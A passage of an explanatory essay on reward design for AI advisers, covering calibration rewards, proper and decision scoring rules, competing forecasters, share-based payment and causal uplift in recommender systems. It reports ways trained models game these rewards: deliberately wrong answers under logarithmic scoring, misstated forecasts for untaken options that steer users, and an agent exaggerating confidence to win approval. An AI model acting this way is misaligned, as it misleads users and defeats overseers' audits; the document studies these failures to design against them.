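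With a penalty fitted to each option, the adviser would know when to make a recommendation but would still choose badly among the options worth recommending, because every success earns 1, whatever its size. Keeping the present plan and renegotiating the contract lose nothing if they fail, so they still earn the adviser 0.98 and 0.80 on average, while the launch earns only about 0.30.

### Paying for stated confidence

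Silence is a crude way to express doubt, because a user might gladly take a 35% chance if told that it was one. The evaluator can instead ask for a recommendation together with a probability, and reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this for factual and mathematical questions with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, considers what might be wrong with it and then states a confidence q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for an incorrect one, its reward is

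y − (q − y)².

The first term is a match reward, which averages p. The second is the Brier penalty, which averages p(1 − p) for an honest report and more for any other. An honest answer therefore earns

p − p(1 − p) = p².

A model with a 35% chance of being right scores 0.1225 on average if it reports 35% confidence, and 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 if it reports certainty. Honest doubt therefore scores higher than claimed certainty, which a match reward could not achieve. An honest model's average score is p², where p is its chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

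Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, and removed some of the necessary passages so that it would often be unsure. They measured calibration by grouping answers according to stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, so that 0 is perfect. This table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone:

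| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics (trained separately) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The model's stated confidence became much more honest, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the average calibration error was still large, at 0.21, so an adviser trained on one kind of problem could badly misstate its chances on another.

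An adviser trained with RLCR can also convey more about its uncertainty than one rewarded for declining to answer. Damani and colleagues trained another model with half credit for declining, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. Such a model learns only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold for answering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging such rewards over many thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence, and that one choice of weights gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR in effect trains the adviser for users with every possible threshold, so each user can apply their own.

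### Why the choice of penalty matters

The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, and a designer might expect any of them to work here. The logarithmic score does not, at least with the same bonus of 1 for a correct answer. An honest answer then earns on average

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

An honest answer with a 0.35 chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 gets no bonus, but it also gets no penalty, because its forecast was perfect. Its reward is therefore 0, which is higher than the expected reward of any honest answer with less than about a 0.65 chance of being right.

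A larger bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of 5, sabotage earns more than honesty only when an honest answer's chance of success is below about 0.02. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier version can fail in the same way if the designer gives calibration more weight than correctness. At double weight, an honest answer with a 35% chance of success earns about −0.1, which is again less than a certain failure earns.

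Damani and colleagues produced the logarithmic failure in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next, but it could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. Trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues found models selectively giving wrong answers on practical datasets under rewards with the same flaw. Such rewards can therefore cause deliberate failure but don't always, and a bounded penalty with the right weight avoids it with little downside.

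Other work has kept the RLCR reward and looked for faults elsewhere. *RL-ARC* (2026) also draws on confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns only from the confidence values it produces. An adviser that always says 90% or more therefore can't learn that 35% would have earned a higher reward. A designer should check the range of stated confidence before training starts.

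### Honest odds for the wrong option

For a factual question, the user wants the answer most likely to be right, so a reward that rises with p is appropriate. For the shop owner, the same reward gives the wrong order. If the adviser reports every probability honestly, the options earn:

| Recommendation | Match reward | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Expected value to the owner |
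|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | $980 |
| B: renegotiate a contract | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 | $8,000 |
| C: launch a product | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.30 | $17,750 |

Both scoring rules rank advice in the same order as the match reward, and RLCR widens the relative gap. Recommending the present plan earns 2.8 times as much as recommending the launch under a match reward, and 7.8 times as much under RLCR. RLCR makes the adviser report p honestly, but it still ranks advice by p. The adviser will truthfully tell the owner that keeping the present plan is 98% likely to work, and has no reason to mention the launch.

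## Why scoring the adviser's forecasts favours predictable options

An evaluator might drop RLCR's bonus for being right and reward only the accuracy of the forecast that comes with each recommendation. Success would then bring no extra reward, so the adviser seems to have no reason to prefer options that are likely to succeed.

It does have a reason, because some options are easier to forecast than others. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a near-certain result and largest for an even chance. To compare options, it helps to turn the penalty into a reward of 1 − 2(q − y)², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a forecast of 50%. With an honest forecast, this reward averages

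p² + (1 − p)².

The table applies it to the shop owner's options and adds a fourth, a launch planned so badly that it is certain to fail:

| Recommendation | Probability of success | Expected accuracy score | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | 0.98 | 0.96 | $980 |
| B: renegotiate a contract | 0.80 | 0.68 | $8,000 |
| C: launch a product | 0.35 | 0.55 | $17,750 |
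| D: launch it badly | 0 | 1.00 | −$5,000 |

Option D scores highest because the adviser can forecast its failure perfectly. A match reward would at least be zero for this option. The accuracy score can also fall when an option improves. For example, raising the launch's chance of success to 0.60 would nearly double its value to the owner but lower the adviser's score to 0.52.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe the same fault for any number of outcomes. The adviser gives each outcome a probability, and the Brier reward is twice the probability of the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Suppose the best option for the user has m equally likely outcomes. An honest forecast gives each one a probability of 1/m, and scores

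2/m − m × (1/m)² = 1/m.

Another option is certain to lead to a single bad outcome, and an honest forecast of it scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, the adviser scores 0.1 on average for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad option, however much better the best option is for the user.

### Letting the user choose

The owner could easily avoid option D by asking for a forecast of every option and then choosing. But the owner can take only one option. The evaluator therefore sees only that option's result and can score only its forecast, so the adviser can misstate the other forecasts without penalty.

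Suppose the adviser reports the true 98% for the present plan, but only 9% for the contract and 9% for the launch. The owner calculates that the options are worth $980, $900 and $850, and keeps the present plan. The adviser's expected score is 0.96, compared with 0.55 if it had been honest and the owner had chosen the launch. An auditor who compares the adviser's stated probabilities with the results will find it perfectly calibrated, because the record covers only the options the owner took.

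Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example, in which one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The user takes whichever has the higher reported chance, and the evaluator uses the logarithmic score. With base-10 logarithms, and 1 added to keep the scores positive, the adviser's choices are:

- **Report both chances honestly:** the user takes the better option, and the expected score is 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70.
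- **Report 0.2 for the better option:** the user takes the other one, and the expected score is 1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or about 0.76.

The lie raises the adviser's score by 0.06 and halves the user's chance of success.

Changing to another standard scoring rule doesn't help. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule works for a user who always takes the option with the highest reported chance. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so if a forecast of q scores s(q) after a success, it scores s(1 − q) after a failure. An honest adviser's expected score is then

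G(p) = p × s(p) + (1 − p) × s(1 − p).

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves this unchanged, so G(0.25) = G(0.75).

For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the true probability p is a straight line. The honest report gives the highest expected score, so G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. If no other report does as well, no line can touch G at two values of p, so G curves upwards everywhere. G(0.5) is therefore less than the average of G(0.25) and G(0.75). Those two values are equal, so G(0.5) is less than G(0.25).

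The adviser therefore gets a higher reward when the user takes the option with the 0.25 chance. It can steer the user to that option by reporting a chance of zero for the better one, and nobody will test that report. A rule that always gives the same reward would remove the incentive to lie, but also any incentive to forecast well.

In Hudson's medical example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% leads to the care that lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 20% means the patient goes without it and the chance stays at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, at which the patient doesn't get the care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.13. Any forecast high enough to trigger the care has an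 expected penalty above 0.41.

The hospital could ask for separate forecasts with and without the extra care, and choose the treatment with the lower chance of death. Correct forecasts are then possible, but they still don't earn the best score. If the forecaster is honest, the patient gets the extra care and the expected penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that the care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the expected penalty is only 0.09 because the untreated patient's death is easier to predict.

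Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove a more general result. Separate forecasts for each action can guarantee that a correct forecast exists, but ordinary proper scoring rules generally still fail to reward it. Most of the theory behind those rules assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, a condition that McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Advice violates this condition because it is meant to influence what happens.

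If an evaluator pays an adviser only for improving on an earlier forecast, easy questions earn nothing extra, and the adviser no longer prefers the most predictable option. It instead prefers the option that the earlier forecast got most wrong. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward lying. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and an earlier forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The adviser agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If it reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind and the adviser earns 0, because it has not improved on the forecast for wind. If it reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the adviser earns 2/9 on average for correcting the forecast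 for solar.

### Treating success and failure differently

Othman and Sandholm fix this with an asymmetric rule. It gives a reward of 2q − q² after a success and −q² after a failure, the same formula as the RLCR reward, so an honest adviser's expected reward is again p². In their example, an honest adviser expects 0.25, while one who steers the user to the weaker option expects at most 0.0625. The user can therefore take the best option every time and also learn its true chance of success.

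The rule works because it ranks the options in the same order as the user does. More generally, Chen and colleagues show that a scoring rule can always draw out the user's preferred option if, and essentially only if, the user's preferences can be represented by a convex function of the outcome probabilities. Expected value meets this condition because it is linear in those probabilities. But the evaluator has to say which outcomes are good, and symmetric rules are attractive because they don't require this. As with a match reward, the ranking is also reliable only if success means the same thing for every option, which isn't true of the shop owner's options.

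Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if a score always rewards the best recommendation, the only thing it can strictly reward the adviser for reporting about that option's results is their expected utility. When there are more than two outcomes, the score therefore cannot also reward an honest report of their variance or of the probability of a particular loss. They explain that rewarding accuracy about anything else makes the adviser recommend options where that other thing is easy to get right. With only two outcomes, the limit leaves no information out, because the expected utility reveals the probability.

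This limit matters to an owner who can't afford a loss. A score of this kind could get the adviser to report the launch's expected value of $17,750, but that figure doesn't show whether the owner could lose $5,000 or $500,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution gives the adviser a share of the user's gain and does not pay separately for the rest of the forecast.

An evaluator may still accept a small distortion in return for better forecasts. Boeken and colleagues find that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a payment based on utility also rewards correct forecasts. The scale decides whether the recommendation survives. Suppose the adviser receives 1% of the owner's gain or loss, plus a bonus in proportion to the accuracy score from the first table:

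| Recommendation | Share only | Share plus a bonus of up to $100 | Share plus a bonus of up to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | $10 | $106 | $971 |
| B: renegotiate a contract | $80 | $148 | $760 |
| C: launch a product | $178 | $232 | $723 |

The launch pays the adviser the most as long as the maximum bonus is below about $400. Above that, the present plan pays more. A designer who combines the two payments should therefore check which option pays the adviser most at the chosen bonus size, and check again whenever the stakes change, because a bonus too small to affect the ranking when decisions are worth thousands of dollars could determine it when they are worth hundreds.

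### When confidence decides whether the user acts

Some users accept a recommendation without comparing options if the adviser sounds confident enough, and an adviser may gain from acceptance itself. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that needs approval to act. The agent reports its confidence, and a person or rule approves the action if that confidence is high enough. The agent's reward combines a proper score with a bonus for approved work. The evaluator in this model scores every report against a result, so missing outcomes don't cause the problem.

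Suppose the owner approves only advice with a stated chance of success of at least 50%. Reporting the launch's 35% chance as 50% adds (0.50 − 0.35)² = 0.0225 to the adviser's expected Brier penalty, so the adviser gains by overstating if approval is worth more than that to it. The incentive remains if the chance of approval instead rises in step with stated confidence. The best overstatement is then the weight on approved work divided by twice the weight on calibration. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the adviser would add about ten percentage points.

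Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent cannot maximise helpfulness, calibration and autonomy at once if there are tasks it cannot do reliably. It can choose the best action and let the approver decide after reporting its doubt, choose the best action and exaggerate its confidence, or restrict itself to conservative actions that clear the threshold without exaggeration. An agent that takes the third option would pass a calibration audit and win approval every time, but would never propose the launch.

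An experiment using best-of-n selection across 540 configurations supported all five predictions, and the results held for two other families of open-weight models. The effects were large, at least 1.1 standard deviations. Small exaggerations are still hard to detect. The number of observations an auditor needs scales with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting an exaggeration half as large requires about four times as many observations.

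One of the solutions Lovén and colleagues identify is to separate the roles. For advice, this could mean that one adviser recommends an option and another, who has no say in the choice, forecasts its result. The evaluator can then score the forecaster with an ordinary proper scoring rule, but still needs a different reward for the adviser who recommends.

### Trying options at random

The false forecasts of 9% paid off because the owner never tried the contract or the launch. According to Chen and colleagues, honest forecasts of every option require the user to take every option with some probability. If the user never takes one of them, two advisers who disagree only about that option face the same expected scores. The same report is then best for both, and it must be false for at least one of them. (With a single adviser there are exceptions, but Chen and colleagues doubt that they are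 useful in practice.)

Even when the user chooses at random, the adviser gains by making the predictable option the most likely choice. To remove this incentive, the evaluator must also divide each score by the probability with which the user took that option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the unlikely ones count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

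Suppose the owner takes the option with the highest reported value with probability 0.98, and each of the other two with probability 0.01. A score for one of the unlikely options then counts 100 times over, which exactly offsets how rarely the owner takes it. An honest adviser expects

0.96 + 0.68 + 0.55 = 2.19,

whichever option the owner favours. Reporting 9% for the contract and the launch would still make the owner favour the present plan, but it would lower the adviser's expected total to 1.04.

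The random choices cost the owner about $265 per decision on average, which is small beside $17,750. The cost would be harder to accept if the list included the supply contract that can lose $500,000, because the owner would sometimes have to sign it. The adviser also has to believe the owner would sign, because if it expects the owner to back out, it can again discredit good options without having its forecasts tested.

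The scores are also noisy. In this example they average 2.19 with a standard deviation of about 13, because most of the expected total comes from the 2% of cases in which the owner takes an unlikely option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), the earlier version of the same paper, adds that smaller probabilities require more training data, and that the amount required grows without limit as they approach zero.

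Simulation avoids much of this drawback, because a bad option hurts nobody there. An evaluator may also be able to run every option from the same starting point, as Caddie does, and so score all the forecasts without choosing an option at random. But the adviser learns to forecast the simulation, so this method is only as useful as the simulation is realistic.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own fix lets the user take the best option every time. Two advisers forecast the result of every option, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's, so their rewards add up to zero. If they disagree about an option, the user believes the more favourable forecast. The user then takes the option that looks best.

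Suppose that, in Othman and Sandholm's example, one adviser lies by reporting 0.2 for the option with the 0.5 chance, and the other is honest. The user believes the honest forecast because it is more favourable, and takes the better option. The liar's forecast for that option is now scored against the outcome, and its expected logarithmic score is about 0.10 below the honest adviser's.

If both advisers tell the same lie, the user takes the weaker option and both earn 0. But either could earn 0.10 by telling the truth about the better option, since the user would believe it. If both instead exaggerate the weaker option's chance as 0.6, the user also takes it, but either adviser could gain about 0.11 by switching to the true 0.25. A predictable option no longer attracts either adviser, because an easy forecast raises both scores equally and the subtraction cancels the gain.

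Hudson proves that when two or more advisers are each scored against the average of the others, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, so none can gain by changing its report alone. In every equilibrium, the user takes the best option and every adviser forecasts it honestly. The advisers have no incentive to lie about the other options, but their forecasts of those options need not be exact. Hudson also proves that no other form of symmetric score achieves this, so an evaluator is unlikely to choose the right form by accident.

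A user who is reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the forecasts instead, if there are two advisers and the user maximises expected utility. With three or more advisers, averaging can fail because one honest adviser may be unable to outweigh the rest. For a long list of options, the user can ask for forecasts about two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options. A user who also wants reliable forecasts of the runners-up can choose at random among only the acceptable options, without risking a terrible one.

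The theorem assumes that all advisers know the same true probabilities. Suppose instead that two advisers both know option 1 has a 0.50 chance of success, but only one knows that option 2 has a 0.40 chance, while the other believes it has a 0.10 chance. If both are honest, the user takes option 1 and both score 0. If the better-informed adviser reports 0.51 for option 2, the user takes that option, and the adviser's expected Brier penalty is 0.078 lower than its rival's. The adviser gains by steering the user to a worse option because its rival was wrong about that option. Hudson considers the assumption less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model, as they did in the experiments.

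Those experiments used an artificial world with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to choose options with higher predicted utility. Training deliberately let the forecasting model improve its score by influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the model became most accurate about the options the user chose. Its accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility levelled off.

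Hudson tried two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, the same model produced two slightly different forecasts with random parts switched off, and these competed against each other. Under both, accuracy improved across all the options and the user's utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

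A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between the two slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence. This matters to an evaluator who hopes to correct a manipulative adviser by retraining it on historical cases, where its forecasts can't affect the choice. The experiments don't show how often ordinary training would produce steering, because Hudson built in the incentive to steer. They also didn't test advisers on real decisions.

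### Asking about events that the advice cannot affect

Another approach is to score forecasts of events whose results the evaluator will see whatever the user does. The evaluator could ask how many people in the town will buy the same kind of product from other shops next year, rather than whether the launch will succeed. The owner can use the answer to judge the launch, and the evaluator can check it even if the owner keeps the present plan. The evaluator should set the questions in advance, because an adviser who could choose them would score highest by choosing easy ones. Someone also has to work out what the answers imply for each option, and a good forecast of demand doesn't show whether this shop could meet it.

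*Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes a general design based on what it calls settlement factorization, which means that an adviser's report may influence the record that determines its payment only through the user's decision. Ordinary proper scoring also needs a stricter condition, action-neutrality, under which the report doesn't affect the probabilities of what the record will show, even through the decision. Action-neutrality fails when the user always follows the advice and the evaluator sees only the result. In that case, the design relies on other methods, such as random choice or competing forecasters, to supply a suitable score, and only protects those methods from interference.

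The paper also works out how much interference a payment scheme can tolerate. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment, and let ε be the largest error in the record's probabilities, whether the adviser's report or the evaluator's bias causes it. The advantage of honest advice over a lie then shrinks by at most

2Lε.

Suppose payments range from $0 to $100 and ε is 0.02. Interference can then reduce the advantage of honesty by up to $4, so honesty remains best if it would otherwise earn at least $5 more than any lie. Multiplying the payments by ten doesn't make the scheme safer, because the possible loss also grows tenfold, to $40. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, such as a commission on one of the options, but they can't compensate for a flaw in the record. An evaluator who uses a language model to judge results should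 therefore keep the adviser's own account of its success away from that model.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues propose instead scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and only the second term makes the adviser prefer predictable options. Their score leaves that term out.

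One way to do this is to observe the same recommendation twice. If two similar shops follow it, with independent results y₁ and y₂, the evaluator can charge the adviser

(q − y₁) × (q − y₂),

which averages (q − p)². An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0 for any option, whether its chance of success is 0.98 or 0.35. This suits an AI adviser that gives similar advice to many users, or one that the evaluator can run repeatedly in simulation. But the results have to be independent. If both shops depend on the same local economy, their successes and failures will tend to coincide, and part of the reward for predictability will return.

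The adviser can still misstate the options that nobody takes, but it gains nothing by doing so. It also gains nothing by steering the owner to the best option, since all honest forecasts earn the same. Even a small share of the owner's gain would then make it recommend the launch. This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which assumes that the evaluator sees only one result for each recommendation.

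## Paying for the value that advice adds

If the adviser receives 1% of the shop owner's gain or loss, the three options rank in the same order for both of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked which other payments always lead an adviser to recommend the best option when the evaluator sees only the result of the option taken. They proved that, apart from a few degenerate cases, every such payment amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the user's result.

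A fixed share leads the adviser to recommend the option it thinks is best, but doesn't reveal how good it thinks that option is. Selling the adviser shares at a rising price does both. Suppose each share pays 0.01% of the owner's gain or loss, and the evaluator charges 1 cent for the first share, 2 cents for the second and so on, whichever option the adviser recommends. An adviser that recommends the launch expects each share to pay $1.775. It buys 177 shares and stops, because the next one would cost $1.78. The owner can then tell that the adviser values the launch at between $17,700 and $17,800.

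| Recommendation | Expected payment per share | Shares bought | Total price | Adviser's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | $0.098 | 9 | $0.45 | $0.43 |
| B: renegotiate a contract | $0.80 | 80 | $32.40 | $31.60 |
| C: launch a product | $1.775 | 177 | $157.53 | $156.65 |

The adviser earns most by recommending the launch and reporting its value honestly. If it pretended the launch was worth $30,000, it would have to buy 300 shares, many for more than they were worth, and its expected profit would fall to $81.

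The evaluator can also give the adviser some shares for free. This matters when every option is likely to lose money, because the adviser would otherwise buy no shares and have no stake in finding the least bad option. But the adviser must never hold a negative number of shares, which would be a bet against the owner. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the same ban on short-selling applies when a user consults several experts, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend options that are likely to fail.

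### Why the payment must be linear

For any given report, the payment has to be a fixed amount plus a constant multiple of the user's result. Any other formula makes the adviser care about the spread of results as well as their average.

Suppose the adviser receives the square root of the owner's gain in dollars. A guaranteed gain of $8,100 pays the adviser $90. An even chance of $20,000 or nothing averages $10,000 for the owner but only $71 for the adviser, who therefore recommends the safer, worse option. A payment proportional to the square of the gain leads the adviser to recommend riskier, worse options instead. On average, it pays 1.6 times as much for a 40% chance of $20,000, worth $8,000 to the owner, as for a guaranteed $10,000.

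Caps are a common departure from the straight line. If the evaluator stops counting gains above $10,000, the launch has an expected score of only 0.35 × $10,000 − 0.65 × $5,000 = $250, which puts it behind even the present plan. A match reward is an extreme case, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the target and is flat everywhere else. (The line has to be straight in value to the user, which differs from money if the user is averse to risk.)

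Linearity also explains why the adviser can't be paid to reveal more than the expected value of the option it recommends. Suppose two plans have the same expected value but different risks, and a third plan is to toss a coin and follow one of the two. All three are equally good for the owner, so an honest adviser must expect the same payment for each, say $100. If one plan paid the adviser less, a tiny improvement would make that plan the best for the owner, but the adviser would still recommend another.

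Suppose the payment also rewarded an exact forecast of the risks. An adviser who gave the coin-toss plan's forecast while the owner followed either of the original plans would be wrong and expect less than $100. But an owner who uses the coin-toss plan always ends up following one of those two plans. An honest forecast for it would therefore earn less than $100 on average, which contradicts the starting point.

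### One adviser and one forecaster

An owner who wants to know the chance of losing $5,000 can ask a separate forecaster, as suggested earlier. That arrangement still needed a reward for the adviser, and a share of the result can provide it. The forecaster sees the recommendation and states the probability of each possible result, and the owner then follows the recommendation. Once the result is known, the adviser receives the share and the forecaster receives a proper score.

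Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example of this kind. One expert names the best action and is paid in proportion to the user's utility, while another predicts the action's results and earns a Brier score. The two experts can hold different beliefs, whereas Hudson's competing advisers must all know the same true probabilities.

The split works only if the forecast doesn't affect the decision. The owner can safely use the forecast to set cash aside in case the launch fails. If the owner also uses it to veto risky recommendations, the forecaster again gains by steering the owner towards whatever is easier to predict. If one AI model gives both the advice and the forecast, the developer has to keep the two rewards separate, because training the model on their sum amounts to giving an adviser a bonus for accuracy.

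### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Paying an adviser in shares rewards them for the owner's whole result, including the part that the advice didn't affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that such a scheme pays even an expert whose information turns out to be useless to the user. They suggest basing the size of the stake on what the user would have paid for the information in advance. To compare advisers, or to decide which users need advice at all, an evaluator has to estimate how much the advice changed the result.

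The usual starting point is a pair of potential outcomes. Let V₁ be the user's total result with the advice and V₀ the result that the same user would have had without it. Then

value added = the average of V₁ − V₀.

If S₁ and S₀ instead record success as 1 and failure as 0, the average of S₁ − S₀ is the uplift. Only one of the two outcomes happens to a given user at a given time. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, call it the observed outcome and the other the counterfactual outcome. The evaluator can't observe the counterfactual outcome, so they have to estimate the average difference by comparing groups of users.

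For the shop owner, the two measures favour different options:

| Option | Uplift | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present plan | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 | 0.03 × $1,000 = $30 |
| B: renegotiate a contract | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.70 × $10,000 = $7,000 |
| C: launch a product | 0.35 − 0 = 0.35 | $17,750 − $0 = $17,750 |

Replacing a match reward with uplift stops the adviser from earning credit for recommending the present plan, which the owner would probably have kept anyway. But uplift still counts every success as 1, so the adviser picks the contract over a launch that adds more than twice as much value.

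The figures in the value-added column are correct only if a recommendation changes nothing but the chance of its own result. If the launch took so much of the owner's time that they lost the $950 they could otherwise expect to save, the launch's value added would be $16,800. Measuring the owner's total result accounts for such side effects.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't always change the advice. The owner's total expected result without advice is the same whichever option the adviser picks, so subtracting it from a share of the total result doesn't change how the options rank. Subtraction matters more when the evaluator credits the adviser only with the result of the action it recommended. Suppose a large customer will renew a $20,000 order with probability 0.98, or 0.99 if the owner phones. An adviser credited with the order expects a higher score for suggesting the call, $19,800, than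 for suggesting the launch, although the call adds only $200.

### Recommendations that nobody needed

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the products, songs or films that a website shows each user, often measure precision, the share of recommended items that the user goes on to buy or watch. Sato, Singh and colleagues (2019) show in *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders* that a list of things a customer was about to buy anyway can have 100% precision and add no sales, while a list with 50% precision can add some.

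Conventional training treats every purchase as an example of a good recommendation. Sato and colleagues excluded purchases made without a recommendation, since recommending those items could not have added a sale. They also counted some items that were neither recommended nor bought as good examples, because a recommendation might have sold them. Their methods achieved the highest uplift, meaning the increase in sales caused by recommendations, in most of their tests on past data. One conventional method tended to recommend popular items, while its uplift version recommended impulse purchases such as pasta sauce and ready meals.

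That result also shows why an evaluator should be careful with uplift. A shop wants extra impulse purchases, but the customer might be better off without them. Sato (2020) developed persuasive explanations as another way to increase the effect of recommendations, in *Optimization and Explanation of Recommenders to Increase the Causal Effect of Recommendations*. Persuasion raises uplift whether or not the purchase is good for the buyer, so an adviser rewarded for uplift has a reason to become pushier.

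A recommender can have higher precision than another but a smaller causal effect. *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) compared three recommenders in simulations based on grocery data. Customers bought 18.7% of the items that one of them recommended, the highest precision of the three, but its recommendations raised the chance of purchase by only 3.0 percentage points, the smallest effect. The recommender with the lowest precision, 13.6%, had the largest effect, 5.1 points. In a similar simulation based on film ratings, one recommender had a respectable precision of 30.8% but a negative effect of 18.6 points.

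#### How many clicks do recommendations cause?

On a real website, the evaluator can't see what users would have done without recommendations. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated this for Amazon without running an experiment. Someone who views winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. They call a click a convenience click if the user would have found the product without the recommendation, and a causal click otherwise.

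They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people and looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. They kept only the jumps, about 4,300 of them, during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed roughly steady. Steady direct visits suggest that the new visitors had no prior interest in the recommended products, so any additional clicks on them were probably due to the recommendations.

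Suppose, for example, that the gloves normally get 100 visits, which produce 12 clicks on the hat. During a jump, they get 500 visits and 24 clicks. The extra 400 visits produced 12 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the 100 ordinary visits would produce 3 clicks, so the recommendation caused at most 3 of the 12 ordinary clicks, or 25%.

Sharma and colleagues' actual estimates were also about 3% and 25%, so at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway. The 25% is an upper bound because the calculation assumes that no ordinary visitors already wanted the recommended product. The estimate covers page views, not purchases, and applies only to the kind of visitor who arrives during a jump. Still, Sharma and colleagues note that it fits an earlier experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by only 5–9%.

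#### Recent results from large platforms

The share of wasted recommendations seems to vary greatly. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Spotify to predict which users would play something without seeing a recommendation for it. Withholding recommendations from those users cut the number shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant.

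Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations were already making a difference. The test doesn't establish this, because it didn't withhold those recommendations. But their explanation for a high figure is plausible: Spotify users have few other ways to discover this content, whereas Amazon shoppers can easily search for a hat.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) compares the chance that Netflix users watch a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. It attributes 51.3% of the gap to the targeted users already being more interested in the title, 6.8% to the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to choosing users who respond especially strongly. These figures come from a statistical model whose predictions about how viewers switch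 between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment.

So a success rate would greatly overstate what Netflix's recommendations achieve, but their effect is still large. According to the model, replacing them with random ones would reduce viewing by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%.

Optimising for the difference can also improve results in practice. Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, argue that targeting users with the highest predicted response wastes effort on people who would have acted anyway. They instead targeted LinkedIn marketing by its estimated effect, and a measure of long-term value rose by 7.20% in a live test. The evidence is modest (p = 0.041), and the new system also changed how LinkedIn explored and allocated its messages, so the causal estimates may not account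 for the whole gain.

### Comparing users with and without the advice

The most reliable way to estimate value added is a randomised holdout:

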